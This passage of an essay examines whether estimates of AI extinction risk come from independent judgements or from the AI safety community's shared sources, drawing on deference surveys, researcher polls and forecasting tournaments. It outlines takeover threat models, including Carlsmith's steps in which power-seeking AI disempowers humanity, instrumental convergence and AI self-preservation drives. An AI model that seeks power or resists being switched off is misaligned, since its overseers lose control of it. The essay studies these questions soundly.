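On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, one commenter replied that many risk arguments have to rely on logic because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter added that when researchers do produce it in weaker systems, people dismiss the experiment as a toy. Both points may be true. But if nobody can check an argument against events, readers have only their own judgement of it, so this defence gives them more reason to ask where the argument comes from.

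One theoretical dispute shows how hard that judgement can be. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which produced humans with desires that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and his co-authors object that evolution can alter only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain. Training adjusts every connection in an artificial network, so they argue that it gives developers much closer control. A commenter replied that the rule for making those adjustments is simple enough to fit into DNA, so developers control much less than the number of connections suggests. Someone with no background in machine learning may well agree with whichever argument they read last.

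### The reply that the arguments are public

Defenders can answer that nobody has to take the community's word for its arguments, because anyone can read them and look for a premise that fails. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the main arguments premise by premise, with counterarguments under each. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* collects objections of all kinds, including the claim that people have ulterior motives for predicting doom.

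Critics have also had years to work on the problem, as Cegłowski's exchange with MIRI is almost a decade old. Some of the more careful criticism comes from inside the community. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace lists gaps in the standard argument but says someone may already have filled them. The Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarises conversations with four researchers, including the newsletter's author, who found the traditional arguments relatively unconvincing. An echo chamber would be unlikely to publish so many objections.

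Internal criticism is a good answer to anyone who thinks the community hides its weak points, but only a partial answer to Sempere, because internal critics are people who found the subject worth their time. One of his colleagues remarked that the researchers the field regards as its sceptics still think AI is a very big deal, and that the people who thought it was nonsense had mostly left.

Defenders can add that outsiders can restate the arguments for themselves. One commenter on the essay by Barnett and his co-authors claimed no deep knowledge of AI safety but had read the book by Yudkowsky and Soares with some friends. They all found flaws in it and then repaired the argument. In the commenter's version, an AI's goals don't have to be alien, because a superintelligent system would be disastrous if it pursued any goal that fell short of what people collectively want. Another commenter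 objected that this was a new argument and that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject it.

A reader who can find faults in an argument and rebuild it has clearly understood it, and isn't just repeating a leading writer. But the commenter traced the repaired version to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and to videos by Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. Restating an argument learned from the community tests whether it makes sense. There is more reason to think the argument wasn't just a product of the community's search if someone arrived at it without the community's help, as Norbert Wiener did.

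Checking the arguments properly also takes time. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) reports that he set aside a few weeks that year to work out what he thought. The task was much harder than he expected and took several months of reading, thinking and talking to people. Few readers will do that, so the rest will have to rely partly on the verdicts of those who have.

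## How many AI risk estimates go back to the same sources

Someone who relies on other people's judgments needs to know how many of them were reached independently. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) worried that there might be only about ten independent judgments about when AI would become powerful enough to transform the world. Members of the AI safety community often asked each other for their "timelines", meaning their forecasts of that date, and often got a year in reply with no explanation of where it came from. Clarke suspected that few of the people answering had studied the question themselves. If so, they were treating one another's answers as new information when most of it came from the same few forecasters.

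Clarke expected this to make people too confident, because they would keep hearing the same view and conclude that the community had more or less settled the matter. Groups of friends might also converge on a date for no good reason. Clarke thought conversations about p(doom) might have the same problem, and asked people who gave a number to say whom they were deferring to.

Evan Gaensbauer, who commented on the essay, had tried in 2018 to trace a forecast that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. More than a dozen people had said this, and when he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted expected it. A couple of those trusted people cited other smart people and, eventually, Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. He may well have known things that outsiders didn't, which would have made it sensible to defer to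 him, but the dozen people were all repeating a single forecast.

### Whom forum users said they deferred to

In October 2022, Clarke also surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, asking whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Respondents could name themselves. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke 2023) reports that the two most common answers were the respondents' own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky (one of the heads of Open Philanthropy) came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third made little difference to the results.

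Clarke then grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. One cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, along with Cotra's forecasting model. Another contained Yudkowsky and MIRI, and a third contained only Kokotajlo. On this grouping, the five people respondents named most often amount to three sources.

The results give Clarke's warning only partial support. Respondents named a wider range of people than Clarke had expected, and more respondents claimed to have their own views. But Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to Cotra or one of the others, which the survey couldn't detect. One commenter thought people might not admit, even to themselves, that they had no independent view. Clarke also didn't say how much study makes a view one's own, so two people who had done the same reading could have answered differently.

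The survey was open to anyone, so its 91 respondents may not represent the forums' users, let alone the people whose estimates reach newspapers and governments. Their answers were self-reported in 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the question was about timing rather than catastrophe.

Later interviews instead asked people not to defer. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports conversations held between March 2023 and February 2024 with experts who tried to answer from their own understanding. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI*, a summary of the same 17 interviews, finds that many experts held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but that more of them opposed standard views than the interviewer had expected. This suggests that some people in the community privately disagree with its publicly shared views, as Carla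 Zoe Cremer had said of an earlier dispute. But asking experts not to defer can't undo years of reading the same writers, so the remaining agreement may still have come partly from those writers.

### Shared evidence and borrowed conclusions

Suppose ten people separately study the same measurements of AI progress and all conclude that dangerous systems are close. Their agreement is good evidence of what the measurements imply, because ten people are unlikely to make the same mistake in interpreting them, but it is no evidence that the measurements are accurate. If nine of the ten had copied the tenth, their agreement would reflect only one person's interpretation, and all ten would share any mistake in it.

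The people involved may not know which of these has happened. Another commenter on Clarke's essay, Emrik, pointed out that someone who hears a forecast along with some technical reasons may believe the reasons were convincing when they actually trusted the speaker. Clarke admitted to having done this often. Emrik said that the case for unfriendly AI in Yudkowsky's essays had made sense in 2014 and 2015, but that accepting it had mostly meant deferring to someone obviously cleverer. So the fact that someone can repeat an argument doesn't prove that it persuaded them, though deference is much clearer when people can't give an argument, as with those Gaensbauer questioned.

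Another clear sign of deference is an opinion that moves people without a new argument. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "Death with Dignity" treated human extinction through AI as virtually certain. It alarmed many readers, although it contained little new argument. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, took this as evidence that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence the community beyond the reasons he gives for them. The inference is fair, though an essay about facing death can frighten people without changing their estimate of the risk.

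In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He cited Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts as evidence. At about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers building such a system in a basement with very little computing power. He thought the world's economic output might then grow by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> in not much more than a week. Recent AI systems have needed enormous amounts of computing power and data.

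Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also thought the danger deserved extremely serious attention. But he worried that newcomers might defer to Yudkowsky, either directly or through people who had already deferred to him, and end up more frightened than the arguments justified.

In the discussion that followed, one alignment researcher replied that people who work on new subjects will have mixed records, since the only way to avoid getting big claims wrong is not to make any. On this view, readers should look to Yudkowsky for ideas worth taking seriously but discount his confidence. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is unusually original, but thought the community had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of disaster was closer to 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

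Another researcher gave an example of why the number matters. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 99.99 per cent, preventing a pandemic that would cause human extinction is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be, because AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. If the chance is below 50 per cent, preventing the pandemic keeps more than half its value. A funder who borrows the wrong person's estimate could therefore make a very large mistake.

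The first researcher also argued that the community had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade, and that this was much better evidence about him than Garfinkel's examples. That holds if people moved because they checked his arguments and found them good, but not if they moved because they trusted him, since their agreement would then just repeat his opinion. Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't done enough to justify his conclusion about how far to defer, and that he should have explained how he chose his examples.

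People can also lose their independence by reacting against someone. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's 2022 essay, called this "anti-deference" and named Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as people others react against. If nobody in the community takes Marcus seriously, his claim that current methods can't lead to human-level AI might even make members expect it sooner. A whole group could shift together this way without anyone copying anyone else. That would come close to an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense.

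### How ideas travel through the community

The best-known academic study of these habits is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues. They examined the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into a single "epistemic community" with its own values and methods of producing knowledge, and that its recruitment and research reinforced each other. For example, a student might join a campus group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company because of forum discussions, and then read the forums' research in the evenings.

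Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation was giving large sums to a group that was already close-knit. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she described a small canon of books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and forum posts that build on one another quickly without peer review. This plausibly explains how one argument reaches thousands of people. But chemistry students share textbooks too, so shared reading doesn't establish whether people accepted the argument on trust. Ahmed also kept meeting people who liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas, so membership doesn't reliably show what someone believes.

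In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) draws on the study to warn about intellectual monoculture and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles that would let outsiders check the community's claims, and supports it partly with a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine of the papers openly discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent.

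Navaie coded all ten papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is under way. A separate audit of eight influential papers had more mixed results. Navaie writes that scores for independent verification were near zero in every area, but the published averages for three of the four areas are between 0.75 and 1 on a scale up to 2. These papers are also technical and concern present-day systems, and few people get a catastrophe estimate from any one of them. The lack of outside checks matters more for shared evidence, because an error in an unchecked experiment could mislead everyone who relies on it, even those who reason carefully.

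*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper by sociologists for an August 2026 conference, traces collaboration networks in AI safety publications and finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to companies. These networks show how an opinion could have spread. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to know what collaborators believed before and after they began working together.

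### The 2013 conversation

Several people whom readers now cite separately were already in contact by 2013, when they met for the strategy discussion that Alexander cites as evidence that Amodei had no commercial motive. According to MIRI's published summary (2014), Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, met with three visitors: Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford; Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. MIRI described all three visitors as members of the effective altruism community. GiveWell (2012) had already compiled notes of a conversation that included Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano. In 2017, Amodei said on a podcast that he and Christiano were OpenAI's whole safety team so far.

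These people did not simply adopt Yudkowsky's views, however. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky opens by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's bad strategy. MIRI's summary lists twelve disagreements between Yudkowsky and others, and names Amodei among his opponents in six. For instance, Yudkowsky worried that an AI meant to make people happy might learn to maximise the number of smiling faces instead, and fill the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found that kind of failure implausible. They also thought it wouldn't be too hard to examine the inner workings of an AI built only to answer questions, whereas Yudkowsky expected such a system to be opaque at first.

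This record is better evidence of independence than anything in Clarke's survey, because it preserves what people said directly to each other before most of them were well known. But all five already agreed that the safety of advanced AI was worth discussing at length (the discussion fills 62 pages), and they may have come to that view in the same way. Karnofsky also kept talking to MIRI. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) covers another meeting the following January and mentions three earlier ones.

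The list of disagreements also slightly weakens one of Alexander's claims. He writes that the leaders of AI companies were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. In 2013 Amodei cared about safety and thought it would be relatively easy to get others to rally behind it, but he rejected one of the main disaster scenarios, so he was not giving the same warning. His early concern still counts against a commercial motive.

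### What the best-known estimates share

Two of the most influential forecasts came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky went on to lead, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2020 Cotra published the "biological anchors" model. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system by comparing it with quantities from biology, such as the computing a human brain does in a lifetime. She then estimated when someone would be able to afford that much computing, but the model doesn't give a probability of disaster.

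The following year her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He broke the scenario into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
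| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10. He based his figure for the first step partly on Open Philanthropy's research into timing, including Cotra's model. If that research were badly wrong and the figure should have been 35 per cent, his original total would drop to just under 3. The other five steps don't depend on Cotra's model, so the two reports overlap only on the first step.

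People who share views about timing can also give very different estimates of catastrophe. Clarke put Christiano in the same cluster as Cotra, and Alexander quotes Christiano as giving a 50 per cent chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Carlsmith's original steps give about 8 per cent, assuming powerful agents become feasible. If people in this cluster were copying one another's estimates, their figures would probably be closer together.

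The same is true of "AI 2027". The scenario has several authors, but its date came from Kokotajlo, who expected 2027 when they began writing and 2028 by the time they finished. His co-authors thought the year plausible enough to put their names to, so counting each of them as a separate forecast of 2027 overstates the number of forecasts. They do disagree about the chance of catastrophe. Alexander, one of the co-authors, reports that Kokotajlo sees about an 80 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, while Pinker puts Alexander's own estimate at between one in five and one in three. In terms of odds, Kokotajlo's estimate is 8 to 16 times as high as Alexander's.

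Funding also connects many of these people. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* counts more than $205 million since January 2024 for groups preparing for transformative AI, and discloses that the same foundation is Transformer's main funder. Estimates can share a funder and still be separate. Carlsmith, who was on this funder's staff, gave 5 per cent, far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty. But funding can affect who is able to spend years on the subject. Testing whether it favours people who are already worried would require comparing what successful and unsuccessful applicants believed before they applied.

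Loi and colleagues object that all such probabilities are personal judgements, unlike the frequencies that come from repeated trials. They are right, and this makes shared sources more important. If two people misremember how often a coin came up heads, someone can toss it again, but nobody can check a catastrophe estimate by running repeated trials.

### From dates to catastrophe estimates

A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive affects someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe only if they think the danger depends on the arrival date. Many forecasters think an early arrival is more dangerous because people would have less time to learn how to control the systems. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if powerful AI arrives before 2030 and 8 per cent if it arrives later. If they raise the chance of an early arrival from 30 to 60 per cent, their overall estimate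 rises from about 12 per cent to about 15. Someone who thinks the danger is the same either way should keep the same overall estimate but expect any catastrophe sooner.

Whether estimates share sources matters for two changes that forecasters announced in late 2026. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

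The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Five days earlier, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Its timing and subject make it the likely source of the estimate. Sentinel's change counts as separate confirmation only if Sentinel had other grounds for it.

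METR has its own ties to the people in Clarke's survey. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and Transformer reports that it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving. These ties matter mainly because outsiders cannot repeat METR's measurement. METR worked from Anthropic's internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A forecaster who builds on the assessment is using first-order evidence about how fast AI is improving, and may reason from it independently, but has to rely on METR's account of what the redacted pages contain, as does everyone else outside the two organisations.

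## What people outside the community estimate

Thousands of AI researchers outside the AI safety community have estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and most of them don't treat it as negligible. This makes it less plausible that concern about extinction comes entirely from the community's habits. But the estimates are harder to interpret than either side usually admits, because the researchers least influenced by the community often seem to have thought least about the question.

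### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest results, from a 2024 survey, appeared in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. All the respondents had published at leading AI venues. Alexander reports that over half of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72 per cent wanted researchers to give AI safety a higher priority.

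That is higher than the usual median of 5 per cent in 2023, when 2,778 researchers replied, but it may not show a rise, because Grace's team words the question in several ways and assigns the versions at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives the wordings and the medians for 2023.

| What researchers estimated in 2023 | Median |
|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
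| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| The chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |
| The chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but researchers with settled views would probably not have produced this pattern. The wording also affected how many people gave high answers: between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. "Over half" was therefore already true for one wording in 2023, and Alexander's figure shows an increase only if it comes from a different one.

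Grace also discusses a much larger wording effect that Ezra Karger and his colleagues found in 2023. They gave one group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. Grace replies that only one study has found this, and that people who wanted to express a minuscule chance as a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 per cent or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing "almost none". These are good reasons to think that researchers who write 5 per cent are not dismissing the danger, but they don't show that the figure is precise.

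An open question gives a very different impression. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers from more than 90 countries answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), very few of them raised existential risk, and asking people for the probability of a disaster described in advance steers them towards extreme answers. That may be true, but a researcher who puts extinction at 5 per cent and thinks a flood of misinformation is certain could easily name misinformation as the bigger worry. The 3 per cent figure doesn't show how many researchers consider extinction a serious possibility, because the open question measures what comes to mind first.

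Worried researchers may also be more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI. In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people and 15 per cent took part, compared with 4 per cent for the UCL survey. If half the respondents put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or more, and researchers with this view were twice as likely to reply as the others, then only a third of the whole field would hold it and the field's median estimate would be below 5 per cent.

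AI Impacts took several precautions against self-selection. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid people to take part. Of those who answered any questions, 95 per cent finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The most useful check is that respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. People who had given the subject so little thought are unlikely to have taken the survey to sound an alarm.

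This is the strongest evidence that concern extends beyond the community, but it is weak evidence that the concern is justified. These researchers said they had discussed the subject a few times at most. Their extensive knowledge of building AI systems may help them judge whether such systems will become very capable. It helps less with judging whether a very capable system would seek power, a question most of them have never had to answer at work.

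### Why familiarity and concern go together

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Of the 111 who responded, about two thirds were academic researchers, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to.

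The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Respondents in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. A researcher's view on whether people can always switch off a misbehaving system was a fair guide to their view on how soon anyone should build advanced systems.

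The best-known result is that 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field's table has 77). Safety researchers don't account for this, because even if all of them agreed, so did nearly three quarters of the other respondents. But someone can agree that researchers should be concerned about a catastrophe and still think it very unlikely. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so the 78 per cent can't all expect a catastrophe.

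Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to survive and gather resources. Field writes in the summary that only 21 per cent had heard of it. This conflicts with the detailed results, in which 37 per cent knew at least a little about it and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Either way, most respondents were unfamiliar with one of the main steps in the risk arguments. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts.

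This conclusion assumes that learning the ideas makes people worried, but being worried could also lead people to learn them. Imagine 200 researchers, of whom 60 are already worried about AI. Half of the worried ones and a tenth of the others read the safety literature, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 44 who read it, 30 are worried (68 per cent), compared with 30 of the 156 who didn't (19 per cent). A survey would still find a strong link between familiarity and concern.

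The same figures could arise if the arguments were very persuasive. Suppose 44 researchers did the reading for reasons unrelated to their views, eight were already worried, and the arguments convinced another 22. Answers collected at one time can't distinguish these two explanations. A better test is to question the same researchers before and after they read the arguments, and to decide at random who reads them. Field's survey included a short version. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a brief passage assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The passages included the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of fears about alignment and, as a baseline, a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. But one brief passage is a weak substitute for the safety literature, and even a large effect would show only that the arguments persuade AI researchers,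 not that they are sound.

A third explanation is that some of the concepts come from the community's own vocabulary. The hardest concept Field tested was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. A researcher who has never met that phrase could still have thought carefully about whether people will keep control of AI. Someone who knows it has probably read Yudkowsky or people influenced by him, so the link between familiarity and concern may partly reflect who belongs to the community.

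In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to the others', or somewhat higher. This gives some reason to doubt that studying the subject changes people's minds very much. If the arguments were overwhelming, or if the community converted everyone who encountered it, the difference should have been larger. Interviews about one particular danger found wider concern. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though the group disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it. These researchers can watch AI take over parts of their own work, so their worry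 needn't come from reading the safety literature.

### Trained forecasters

Forecasters with a good record on other subjects might estimate AI risk better than AI researchers, who have no special skill in estimating probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 specialists in threats to humanity and 89 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. From June to October they made estimates, argued about them in teams and revised them, with rewards for persuasive reasoning. Karger and his colleagues reported the following year that the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion had done very little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

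Critics of the community can point out that the more worried group also had closer ties to it. About 42 per cent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The failure to converge is also a problem for defenders, because if the risk arguments were as strong as some of them believe, intelligent people who were good at weighing evidence and had an incentive to listen should have moved further towards the specialists.

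The participants also estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists came closer. Superforecasters put it at 2.3 per cent and specialists at 8.6 per cent, and AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters' experience with elections and wars had apparently not prepared them for its speed. This is a reason to discount their extinction estimate somewhat, but they could be badly wrong about a mathematics contest and still be right that people will keep control of AI systems capable of winning it.

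The institute now questions a standing panel. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the panel's first forecasts, which fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. The research team included Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, and Arvind Narayanan, who is well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology. The project would be hard to attribute to the AI safety community alone, although the institute has received funding from Open Philanthropy.

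According to the summary in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compress years of research into days or weeks, and develop new cures for cancer by itself. Experts gave a 28 per cent chance of slow progress, in which AI remained a useful assistant. One reader who compared the summary with the full report objected that the summary seriously misreported the answers to this question, so both percentages may be unreliable.

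By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer seemed to expect less from AI than experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists predicted when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so even the 2028 forecast may be too late.

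These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, not of the chance of catastrophe. But they do weaken one explanation for the low extinction estimates of 2022, that superforecasters can't imagine AI improving quickly. If superforecasters still put the chance of extinction well below 1 per cent while expecting faster progress than the experts do, their disagreement with the community must be about later steps in the risk argument, such as whether a capable system would seek power and whether people could stop it. A new round of extinction estimates from the same people would be more informative than another survey of either group alone.

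### Hinton and Bengio

Defenders often name Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both went public with their fears in 2023, as independent witnesses. Alexander quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10 and 50 per cent. We need to know what caused the two men's alarm to judge how much it adds to the community's.

Hinton explained his change of mind in interviews after leaving Google in May 2023. He had long assumed that artificial networks would improve as they became more like brains. Then he saw that large language models held far more knowledge than any one person, though they had perhaps a trillion connections compared with the brain's hundred trillion. He concluded that their way of learning might be better than the brain's. Thousands of copies of a model can also share what each learns almost at once, whereas people have to teach one another slowly. He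 had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to overtake people, and no longer thought it would take that long.

These reasons come from Hinton's own field, so he didn't need LessWrong to reach them. But they support only the first of the four steps in the risk arguments, that AI will outperform people. Hinton's explanation of why such a machine might be dangerous was that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that gaining more control helped with all the others. This is instrumental convergence, which most of Field's respondents didn't know, and Hinton had had opportunities to hear about it. The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Nick Bostrom describes a conversation between the two men in which Hinton said he didn't expect such AI before 2070.

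Hinton's view of when AI will surpass people is therefore more independent of the community than his view of what it will do afterwards. His history also counts against the idea that the community simply persuaded him. He had met its best-known philosopher by 2015 but did not become an activist until the machines themselves surprised him.

Bengio's account is similar. He told a United States Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that recent systems had persuaded them it might take only years or decades. He too had met the wider concern long before, since he, Hinton and Yann LeCun all signed a 2015 open letter on keeping AI beneficial, organised by the Future of Life Institute, which is part of the AI safety community. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were alarmed and LeCun was not, so the early contact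 didn't determine what they came to think.

Picking out two eminent people who worry about extinction would prove little, because any large field contains some. Alexander's choice of the three Turing Award winners is fairer, because they won the prize for work unrelated to extinction risk. Two of the three are worried, but three people is still a tiny sample. Hinton and Bengio have also been close colleagues for decades and reacted to the same few systems in the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers who noticed different things.

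### How independent the outsiders are

The AI Impacts survey has ties to the community that it studies. Grace has long worked on AI risk, and the 2022 invitations carried various combinations of names, including MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The logos Grace tried made no clear difference to the response rate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the project alongside effective altruism and reports critics' complaint that speculation about the far future distracts from harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. The ties could well influence which questions Grace's team asks and which results it puts first, but they are less likely to influence the estimates that researchers give.

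Surveying a different audience can change the answer far more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the first AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent and their mean was 50.5 per cent. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Later progress in AI and the altered wording may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are not a representative sample.

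It is also becoming hard to find people who haven't heard the arguments. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that the post announcing Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 had 24.1 million views within two days. The coverage didn't always make clear who was an outsider. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano is a pioneer of AI safety research and one of the people Clarke's respondents most often said they deferred to.

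Two months later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. Sandle took this as a sign that unease had spread well beyond safety campaigners. It probably has, but a researcher might want a slowdown because of concerns about jobs or cyberattacks, and by November almost anyone in the field could have picked up the fear of extinction from the news.

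Older surveys are more useful here because they came before most of this publicity. In Grace's first survey, in 2016, 352 researchers gave a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median was still 5 per cent in 2022 and 2023. If the community's growing influence were producing the concern, the figure should have risen as the arguments reached many more people. But the release of ChatGPT had no visible effect on it either, even though researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The community may therefore have had little influence on the estimate, but the evidence about AI doesn't seem to have had much either.

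## Whether recorded AI behaviour makes the source of the arguments irrelevant

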